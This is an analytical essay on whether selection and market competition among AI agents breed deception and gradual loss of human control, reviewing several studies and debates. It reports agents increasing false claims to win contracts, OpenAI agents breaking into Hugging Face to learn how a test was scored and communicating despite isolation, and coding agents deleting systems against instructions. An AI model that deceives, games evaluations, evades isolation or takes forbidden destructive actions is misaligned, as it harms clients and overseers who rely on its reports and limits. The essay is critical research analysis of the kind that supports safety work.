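The first premise is the easiest to accept. Hendrycks expects many different agents because users have different needs, and compares them to web browsers. Google's Chrome took users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's later browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The browser market therefore showed variation, unequal success and inheritance by imitation within a few decades.

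To support the second premise, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. In 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with explicit rules that people could read. Modern systems learn on their own, and their makers can't fully explain what they do. Hendrycks blames competition for this loss of transparency. Competition probably contributed, but programs with readable rules also failed at many tasks that modern systems can do, so developers might have abandoned them even without rivals.

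In the third premise, selfish behaviour means behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has any selfish intention. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it will tend to earn more if it rarely gets caught. An agent that is hard to switch off also tends to stay in use longer.

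But Hendrycks says that usefulness also helps agents spread, and that an AI that puts someone out of work is often selfish. By that standard, a dishwasher that replaces a hotel's kitchen porter is selfish. Such a broad definition makes the premise more plausible, but it also makes the premise less of a reason to expect agents that lie or seek power.

The fourth premise concerns several reasons why animals and people help one another. One is reciprocity, which Hendrycks expects to fail once people have little to offer in return. Another is kinship. Natural selection can favour helping a relative if

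r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. People and AI agents are hardly related in this sense, so r is close to zero. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows from the correct version.)

Groups whose members help one another can also beat groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replies that groups of AI agents would do better without people, unless people added something.

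High intelligence may not make AI agents moral in a way that protects people. Hendrycks notes that it would do so only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI agents act on them. Any of these conditions could be false.

The points about reciprocity and groups apply only when people contribute little. People currently supply the chips and electricity and make up most of the customers, so an agent that nobody wanted to help would not last long.

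### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that it will happen, but in a narrower sense, meaning blind selection that nobody directs, to predict its results.

Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so dog breeding meets all three conditions for evolution by selection. Yet it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds, because people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and think this describes AI so far, since developers decide which systems to build and release. A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army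 could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

Competition between companies might still produce systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

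The comparison works best for harms that fall on the customer. A passenger who picks a careless airline risks dying in a crash, but the owner of a trading agent profits when it cheats strangers. Customers would favour the dishonest agent unless courts or regulators made cheating unprofitable. Boudry and Friederich include regulation and liability among the pressures that shape AI, so their conclusion depends partly on how well regulation and liability work.

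People also can't select against a trait they don't notice, which is the difficulty in Ely and Szentes's model. A selfish agent that understood how people were choosing might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent would already be selfish, so selection would not explain how it became so. They add that selfishness could increase gradually only if it escaped effective correction for many generations. These are good replies to the claim that selection creates scheming agents from nothing, but they are weaker against the possibility that training produces a little selfishness by accident and selection then preserves it.

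Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They think the danger to people could be grave if highly intelligent AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, current trends may soon produce such systems. The abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

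Müller and colleagues think AI could evolve much faster than living things. In most animals and plants, useful changes depend on chance mutations. According to the technology site Stuff, an AI system could pass on what it had learned, or work out which abilities it needed to survive and find code that provided them. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

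However, agents can evolve much more slowly than they copy themselves. A program can copy itself in seconds, but it may take months to find out which agents are profitable in a market. If each round of selection took a month, 25 rounds would take about two years.

The danger they describe doesn't require AI that is better than people at everything. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their argument that AI and people already use the same energy and computing power, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources people need. They therefore want complete human control over AI reproduction. Partial control could even favour the systems that evade it, because those would be the ones to leave copies.

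Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues first in a newsletter and then in a shorter PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. Müller and colleagues cite many AI techniques that improve prompts and models through repeated variation and selection. Boudry classifies these as domesticated because people define the tests and control reproduction at each stage. Müller and colleagues answered in PNAS with *The Threat of Evolvable AI Is Too Grave to Be Left to Intuition*.

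The two sides disagree more about how likely feral AI is than about what it would do. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which takes the domestication side, calls the paper warning of feral AI important and repeats that feral superintelligent AI could be a grave danger.

A reply in the comments on Boudry's newsletter offers computer viruses as evidence. Self-spreading programs have circulated since the 1980s without taking over the internet, which is good evidence that defenders can contain them. It is poor evidence about evolution because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves write, most computer viruses have no source of variation, so they can spread without evolving.

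### Twenty agents in two markets

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how selection affects a population of agents that have no information about it. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In every round they all received one arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

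Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. A wrong answer cost 500 in one market, while in the other wrong answers cost nothing but each token the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. Neither the agents nor the Claude instance that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules or received any feedback.

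At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so it lost roughly 210 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round | Original agents with surviving descendants |
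|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers cost money** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| **Neutral** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market came to include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Selection in the token market was so strong that in eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. An agent that wrote 160 tokens still lost 60 units a round, so the pressure to write less continued.

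### Correlated traits

The most important result is that accuracy collapsed even though the token market did not reward wrong answers. This happened because length and accuracy are correlated traits, which tend to change together. With the model's separate reasoning mode turned off, an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps, and an agent that wrote nothing had to guess most of the digits. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token count and accuracy was 0.82.

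In the earlier example, suppose the agents that write 200 tokens are right 20% of the time and those that write 400 are right 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy is 50%. If the brief agents leave 1.2 successors each and the others leave 0.8, average accuracy falls to 44% in one generation, even though nobody rewarded mistakes.

Animal breeders have also produced traits they didn't want. They bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. By Boudry's definition, Pilgrim and colleagues' agents were fully domesticated too, because the researchers decided how they reproduced. The experiment therefore makes domestication less reassuring, since people can control reproduction completely and still get an unwanted trait if it accompanies one they select for.

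Pilgrim and colleagues mention two other correlations of this kind in language models. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and training it for human approval can make it flatter people even when that makes its answers less accurate. The researchers chose the link between length and accuracy because it was already well known, but other correlations may be much harder to predict.

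### The neutral runs and the limits of the experiment

Random removal can change a small population, an effect biologists call drift, but drift alone should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others. The paper's test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten neutral runs, so Claude may tend to make prompts more detailed when it rewrites them. The second term of the Price equation would capture this bias. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the rise is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of tests they ran, but they don't rule out such a bias.

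The possible bias makes the rise to 94% weaker evidence of selection, since accuracy reached 67% without any selection. However, the accuracy market replaced fewer than 20 agents per run, compared with nearly 50 in the neutral version, so the bias had fewer chances to affect the result. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence because the bias would have raised accuracy.

The researchers supplied the copying rule, so the experiment can't show that agents in a real market would reproduce this way. A company might repair an unprofitable agent instead of replacing it with an altered copy of a profitable one. The agents also didn't trade or take customers from one another, and an agent with the same prompt would have gone bankrupt just as quickly alone. The experiment tests market selection without most of the usual competitive pressure. The researchers used only one model and one kind of task, and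 they adjusted some settings after a pilot.

The token market was also unrealistic because its customers paid full price for wrong answers. A market that both charged agents for tokens and fined them for errors might have had a different result. In such a market, an agent that writes 443 tokens per answer and is right 94% of the time would pay 443 units per answer, plus fines on 6% of its answers. One that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time would pay 160 units, plus fines on 90%. The more accurate agent would pay less on average if the fine were above about 337 units, and the fine in the accuracy market was 500. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run such a market, but they suggest it as a next step.

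Real customers can often check arithmetic, but they can't easily check a long legal summary or a medical opinion. Since most real services charge for tokens or limit them, a similar decline is most likely where nobody checks the work.

Selection can also make agents more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about donating to one another. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose inconsistently among those built on Gemini 1.5, and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The agents knew the rules. The study also had no version in which survival didn't depend on success, so it can't separate the effects of selection from those of changes in the advice. But the differences between models suggest that the result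 of selection depends on the model as well as the market.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some experiments that use the word "evolution" involve no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents revised their own instructions after competing for contracts. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and private descriptions of what two bidders could really do. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' public claims. Another copy audited those claims against the private descriptions.

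After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| | Bids won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | Turns with deceptive content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max-Preview** | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp** | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
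| **Kimi-K2** | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| **GPT-5** | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| **Grok-4** | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously and is evolutionarily stable, but the table doesn't support either claim well. The agents made false claims in 84–94% of sessions before they rewrote anything, so deception intensified rather than emerged. The study also had no population in which variants could spread or die out, so it couldn't test evolutionary stability.

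It is also uncertain how much the lies helped the agents win. On average, the share of bids won rose from 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. The agents may have learned other things, such as how to answer the client's main concern. Two evenly matched bidders would each win about half the time, so the tested agents seem to have started at a large disadvantage, which would make honesty less rewarding than usual.

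Agents that revised their instructions with honesty as a goal could also win, and Gemini won every time. But the number of distinct false claims rose to more than five per session for Gemini and Kimi. Ying and colleagues define the measure this way, but cite it when they say these agents needed greater "rhetorical intensity".

The study is better evidence about how well a strategy transfers to new scenarios. Agents that revised their instructions in one scenario then competed in nine new ones. When the goal had been deception, Gemini and Qwen won every new contest, whereas Qwen won 67% of them when the goal had been honesty. A dishonest strategy that works in many trades is easier for other firms to copy.

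El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) concerns training, which changes a model's weights. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, it found that agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. As with the collapse in accuracy, rewarding one thing had a side effect, but this one did not require any agent to go bankrupt.

These differences affect who could stop a harmful trait. The owner of an agent that rewrites its own instructions can restore the old ones, and a developer can change what it rewards in training. Selection works on the whole population, so if one owner corrects an agent, another owner's agent with the same trait may simply take its place. Rewriting and training can still produce the variation that selection acts on. If one agent discovers a deceptive tactic that wins more contracts, and other companies copy that agent, the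 tactic spreads.

### Signs of evolution outside the laboratory

AI products probably already evolve in the weak sense that browsers do, since companies copy successful rivals and abandon failures. To show that they evolve in a stronger sense, researchers would first need records of descent. Websites that host open models often list the model each one is derived from, so researchers could check whether a trait such as flattery predicts how many descendants a model has. They would also have to check that the descendants keep the trait.

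A trend alone would not show selection, because the average length of agents' answers would also fall if every developer decided to make its agents briefer. Researchers would need a comparison like the neutral runs, such as descendants that people picked without regard to their success. They would also have to separate the trait's effect from the effects of price and advertising, since a flattering model might spread only because it was free.

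The most worrying finding within a domesticated market would be a trait that kept spreading even though developers were trying to remove it and customers said they didn't want it. That would suggest that people controlled the copying but not the result. Feral evolution would require agents that start their own copies, pass on their differences and survive at different rates without anyone choosing among them. No verified population of self-supporting agents exists yet, so nobody has been able to look for feral evolution.

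## The argument from competition to loss of control

Agents that copied themselves without anyone's permission would be out of human control. Critch and Kulveit et al. worry about a less obvious loss of control, in which owners approve every step and people still end up unable to change the result. Whether this could happen depends on whose control is at stake, what they control and how much they would give up to use it.

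### Control by whom, and of what

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It mentions a farmer who can't cook and stays hungry however good his harvest is, because controlling his field doesn't enable him to make a meal. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if pricing agents made the supply of insulin erratic, patients could no longer plan their treatment, even though nobody else had taken control of it.

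Control has four requirements in their account. For a regulator that wants every lender to keep human reviewers, they would be:

- goals: it can choose an aim, and change the aim if it proves unattainable
- a control loop: it can find out what lenders are doing, decide on a response and carry it out
- variety: it has enough staff, time and different responses for whatever the lenders might do
- alignment: its own departments and inspectors pursue the same aim

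A regulator that lacks any one of these can lose control. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors overseeing five hundred lenders that change their software daily may have a clear aim and the legal power to impose fines, but it doesn't have enough variety.

Control also depends on whether we consider a single agent or the whole market. The owners of the two lenders can each have complete control of their own agents, yet neither lender can keep its reviewers without losing money to the other. Society can also keep control of the market when an owner loses control of an agent, because a bank can freeze the agent's account and a computing company can switch it off.

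Being unable to stop something is different from being unwilling to accept the drawbacks of stopping it. Governments could prevent most road deaths by banning cars, but they choose not to because people want to drive. A government that changed its mind could phase cars out over time.

However, people who choose to rely on automated firms can gradually lose the ability to stop. Suppose a city hands its food deliveries to such firms. In the first year, switching them off would mean a few days of queues while the old drivers came back. Twenty years later, the drivers have retired and the warehouse aisles are too narrow for people, so switching the firms off would mean weeks of hunger. The switch still works as well as it did in the first year, but the city has lost control because it can no longer withstand the consequences of using it.

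### Degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort losses of control by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard they are to interrupt. This gives three grades:

- deviation: harm that people can contain fairly easily, and that costs less than about $1.4 billion
- bounded loss: great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with difficulty and at great cost
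- strict loss: permanent damage of the greatest severity, such as human extinction

The $1.4 billion figure is a threshold that the American government has used for national emergencies, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. Such an incident would usually count as a deviation. It would be a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which covers any failure to direct a model reliably, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

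The middle grade runs from $1.4 billion in damage to just short of extinction, which the scale puts at $550 trillion, almost 400,000 times as much. The chart also uses a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so it can't distinguish a disaster that ends within a week from a small harm that never ends.

This is a serious gap for the argument about competition, because the loss of control it predicts could be permanent and still leave people comfortable. People who had plenty to eat but no influence over their economy would have suffered little damage in dollars. Stix and colleagues leave such disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain for their method.

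### Five premises

The argument from competition to loss of control has five premises:

1. Automated firms outcompete firms that people run.
2. Competition leads owners to remove human review.
3. People come to depend on what the automated firms produce.
4. The firms' aims move away from what people want.
5. Institutions can no longer correct the firms.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%.

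Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. If that outcome could happen only if all these premises were true, their probabilities would need to average at least 87% to match his estimate.

### Whether automated firms win

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect AI to replace human workers even if it isn't better at the work. A firm can copy a trained agent for the price of the computing, whereas a new engineer takes years to train. Governments also tax and regulate human work much more heavily than work done by software.

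Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and payroll taxes add $10,000, while an agent that does the same job costs $55,000. The agent uses more resources, but the firm saves $5,000 by choosing it. The government could reverse this result by changing its taxes.

A firm that combines people and agents may beat both an automated firm and a traditional one, as long as people remain better at part of the job. Luna's shop, which lost money under an AI manager, suggests that today's agents still need help with much of ordinary business. The usual reply is that the combination is temporary, because every improvement in AI removes another reason to keep people.

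That reply is a forecast about AI's abilities, and competition only determines how quickly firms make use of them. The premise is already plausible for some software businesses, but much less so for plumbing businesses.

### Whether review disappears

Firms that insist on strict human oversight could fall behind, as the careful lender did. Oversight can also weaken without competition. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in AI, security and related fields. It concludes that people supervise agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally hand over decisions.

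But review doesn't have to slow a firm down. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, a reviewer who checks 100 of them the next morning doesn't delay any of them. A fault that affects one decision in a thousand would turn up in her sample about once every ten days, so she would probably find it within a few weeks. Customers and insurers may also insist on review.

Sampling works for faults that repeat, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible act. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A review the next morning would have come too late to prevent it.

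Competition is therefore likely to remove human approval from decisions where speed pays. It gives firms much less reason to abandon cheap checks afterwards.

### Whether people come to depend on the firms

Dependence can begin before the technology works. If students expect AI to read X-rays within ten years, fewer will train as radiologists. Hospitals then run short of radiologists and have more reason to buy the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

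In one of Critch's Production Web stories, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive.

However, people already depend on electricity and running water without having lost control of either. Governments regulate both closely, in large part because people depend on them. A government can take over a failing water company because the company's engineers will keep working for the new owner. Taking over a company would be much harder if only its own automated agents understood how it worked.

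Competition can make dependence less dangerous. If ten automated firms each deliver a tenth of a city's food, the city can close any one of them and let the others expand. This doesn't work if the fault is in an AI model that all ten use, because the city would then have to close them all. How much harm a shutdown does depends on whether people still have the skills to take over and whether the alternatives share the same weakness.

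### Where the owners lose

Depending on automated firms would not be a disaster if they kept doing what people wanted. In the comments under Critch's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why they would stop. He argued that an aligned firm can automate everything, trade with other automated firms, produce as fast as they do, and give the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its agents would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Agents that knew they could help their owners and didn't would be misaligned, so Christiano thought the stories were about a failure of alignment.

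Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. An automated chief executive might start by meeting its board regularly to check that it was doing what the board wanted. These meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them to keep up with competitors. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one.

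Critch also pointed out that 0.9999 is nearly 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Tiny losses of alignment could similarly compound into a total loss, but only if nobody ever corrects them, and a single successful meeting could restore much of what the company had lost.

Christiano replied that an AI manager that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board wants is a typical case of misalignment, so the two were partly disagreeing about what "misalignment" means. Another commenter suggested that they might really disagree about how much work it takes to check an AI manager. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a company gains little by skipping the check, and a modest regulation could restore it. A company would be far more tempted to skip a check that takes nearly as much work as training the system did, but a system that needs that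 much checking was also far from aligned to begin with.

They also disagreed about how fast owners with human aims would fall behind. Critch expected firms whose only aim is to acquire more resources to outcompete the rest. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly, because meeting people's needs costs little in a huge economy. He estimated that if owners save 99% of their income on average, one who saves 95% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

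The loss could be even smaller. If everyone earns the same return and saves a fixed part of it, the owner who saves 95% loses about 31% of their share but becomes roughly 6,900 times richer.

These figures assume that caring about people doesn't reduce an owner's return. The careful lender earned a much lower return than its rival, so it lost most of its share within thirty years. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much it costs a firm to look after people. Selection is very slow if this costs a few per cent of the firm's growth, but if it costs most of the firm's profit, owners who insist on it could lose nearly all their influence within a lifetime.

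Christiano also asked why American and Chinese industries would cooperate better than their governments do. A manufacturer that gave its methods to a foreign rival would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that simple aims, such as producing more, are easier to agree on than complicated ones, such as protecting human values. He suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Such a deal could raise production, but it doesn't explain how the companies would overpower the countries they operate in.

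### Owners and customers

Everyone could rely on ownership by holding shares in an index fund, which owns a small part of every company on a list, and governments could tax AI firms to support anyone without shares. This could work, but most people in the world own no shares today, so ownership would protect them only if somebody gave them shares.

Wealth doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families remained rich, so the comparison is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose their livelihoods.

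Shareholders also have interests besides the value of their shares, so a firm can serve them perfectly as investors and still harm them. A reader of Critch's essay gave the example of a company that raises its share price by poisoning the society its shareholder lives in.

Customers have power over firms too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so a company that ignores consumers gives up most of the market. But consumers need income to spend, and about 60% of output currently goes to workers. McAllester's use of Kantorovich's theorem implies that profit-seeking firms serve whoever can pay, so most people would lose their influence as customers if wages disappeared and nothing replaced them.

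At first, those who could pay would be the human owners of the firms. An economy that served only a few rich people would be terrible for nearly everyone else, but it would still be under human control. For humans to lose control of the economy, the owners would have to lose control of their firms as well.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point about wages to culture and the state. They argue that these systems, like the economy, have served people fairly well because they couldn't function without people. Voting, strikes and boycotts are the visible ways people influence them. The systems' need for human work and cooperation may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

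| | Why it has needed people | How this has protected them | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | They do the work and buy the goods | Workers have money, so firms make what they want | AI workers, and sales between automated firms |
| **Culture** | They create ideas and pass them on | An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them | AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas |
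| **State** | They pay taxes, fight and run the administration | Rulers have to keep taxpayers, soldiers and officials fairly content | Taxes on AI profits, automated police and automated offices |

A cultural example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney did little harm, people did much of the spreading, and companies now usually modify their models to suppress the character.

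The history of states provides stronger evidence. Rulers who needed an educated workforce and a willing army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A "rentier state", funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, can buy the loyalty of its army and elite while asking little of other citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI firms could be in a similar position. If its police were automated, it would also have less to fear from them, because they might never refuse an order.

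Norway is an exception, since it grew rich on oil and remained democratic. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive such a windfall. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to run the country, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that no longer needed people at all.

Pensioners are another exception. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Their votes count only as long as officials, judges and soldiers, whom the state needs, act on the result.

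### How the three could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as correct failures. A healthy state might repair a failing economy, or public opinion might restrain a failing state. But the tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Even a successful fix can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. People have enough to live on, but they now depend on a government they used to fund. This gives the government more power over them and removes one of its reasons to listen to them. If the country responds by giving voters more direct power, its decisions will depend more on public opinion, which AI systems may increasingly shape.

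Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have less and less say in decisions but may grow richer and safer, so it could easily look like success for years. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or a place to live. This requires further developments, such as AI firms outbidding people for land and energy, so evidence for relative disempowerment is not enough to predict absolute disempowerment.

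A version of the argument later appeared as a position paper at a machine-learning conference. The argument rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, which can show that each step is possible but not how quickly one would follow another.

### Critics and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, accepts the paper's argument that cultural ideas have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human work obsolete. The critic also praises the paper for showing how competition contributes to the more familiar dangers of misaligned AI and concentration of power.

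If every AI system obeyed its users and many people owned AI firms, it is not obvious who would take people's influence away. One of the paper's authors answered in another discussion that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and use most AI. Agents would then serve the ministry or company that uses them. If these organisations serve people much less well than they appear to, obedient agents could make them more powerful without making them serve people any better.

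A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes corrigible AI, which accepts correction and works as an extension of its user. The commenter compares it to gaining artificial legs instead of being carried in a sedan chair, but admits that the proposal is far from a technical plan. A reply notes that the paper's authors disagree with this solution. Corrigible agents would strengthen whoever had them, so they would do little for people who couldn't get good ones.

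Other critics think people would see the danger coming, especially with AI advisers, and act in time. Some also doubt that the more likely outcomes would be bad, and think they might only seem alien to us.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replies to critics who count on one institution to correct another, as when states regulate economies or culture influences states. Kulveit grants that each of these answers is reasonable on its own, but argues that all the institutions weaken at once as people are needed less. Each time one is relied on to correct another, it has more to do to keep people in power.

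This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the rescuing institution won't weaken too, but it doesn't show that all three would weaken at the same speed. If a state still needed human soldiers and officials twenty years after firms had stopped needing workers, it would have twenty years to write new rules before its own incentives changed as much.

### States' power to compel

Governments can also use force. Another commenter under Critch's essay wrote that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output. Their governments had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If AI advisers told them honestly about the danger, a handful of leaders could force everyone to slow down. The commenter thought these leaders would act for the same reason they avoid nuclear war, because they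 would die along with everyone else.

Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more. He described a country in which a business culture that cares only about power slowly gains ground. This culture makes the country slightly more productive, so its rivals tolerate similar cultures of their own. No single step is alarming enough to bring the leaders together.

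Regulators could miss such a change too. Critch notes that antitrust policy relies on showing harm to consumers, which is hard to do when companies sell excellent goods very cheaply.

A government's ability to use force is therefore a strong objection to the idea that automated firms could openly defy it in the near future, since it can locate data centres and cut off their power. The objection is weaker if the change is slow and makes voters richer every year, because the government might not want to act until acting had become too expensive.

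### Corporations and markets

Human corporations are a useful test because they already have some of the features that worry Critch. A large company can outlive its founders, replace its entire staff and still pursue profit. Leggett, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett argues that where the law is weak, a company can have a legal duty to harm people if this benefits its shareholders.

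The market as a whole clearly persists without anyone directing it, and people depend on it for food and medicine. Yet governments tax companies, ban products and break up monopolies, so competition can continue without direction and still be under human control.

Tobacco shows both the strength and the limits of this control. Researchers had good evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, but the industry resisted restrictions for decades. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws have nevertheless helped reduce the share of American adults who smoke from over 40% in the mid-1960s to little more than 10%. People kept control of the industry in the end, but millions of smokers died in the meantime.

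The correction also relied on people in ways that automation could change. Former employees revealed what the companies knew, juries awarded damages, and officials enforced the rules. An automated company would have few employees who could expose it, though investigators might find its agents' records easier to search than managers' memories. Corporations are good evidence that the first three premises don't inevitably lead to the last two, but weaker evidence about a world where courts and regulators are automated too.

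### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their computer-security skills. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source a week after the attack ended, and contained them. Less than three weeks before the attack, Bollinger and colleagues had written that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of AI operating outside human control.

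The incident was a serious lapse of direction, because OpenAI's agents did something that the company had not asked for and did not notice in time. It was not self-sustaining competition, because the agents were cooperating, OpenAI paid for their computers, and no rival's success forced them to continue. Under Stix and colleagues' grading, it would count as a deviation unless it caused more than about $1.4 billion of damage.

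In Chin and colleagues' terms, the failure was in the control loop. OpenAI could intervene once it knew what had happened, but took a week to find out. It could also stop the agents without doing much harm, because nobody depended on them. If the same agents had been delivering a city's food, OpenAI could still have switched them off, but it would have had much less freedom to do so.

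## Ways to interrupt or limit the competition

OpenAI could shut down its own agents, but no single party could shut down competition among agents with many owners. People who want to limit that competition can change individual agents, the rules under which agents deal with one another, or the supply of resources agents need.

| What changes | Examples | Who must agree | Main cost | What could defeat it |
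|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The single agent** | Registration, liability, licences | One legislature | Paperwork and slower launches | Unregistered agents, and owners who can't pay damages |
| **The rules of interaction** | Separate markets for agents, trading halts | Whoever runs most of the places where agents trade | Some useful trades don't happen | A rival market without the rules |
| **The supply** | Limits on chips, land reserved for people | The owners or makers of the scarce input | Less useful work by agents | Hidden stocks, or software that needs fewer chips |

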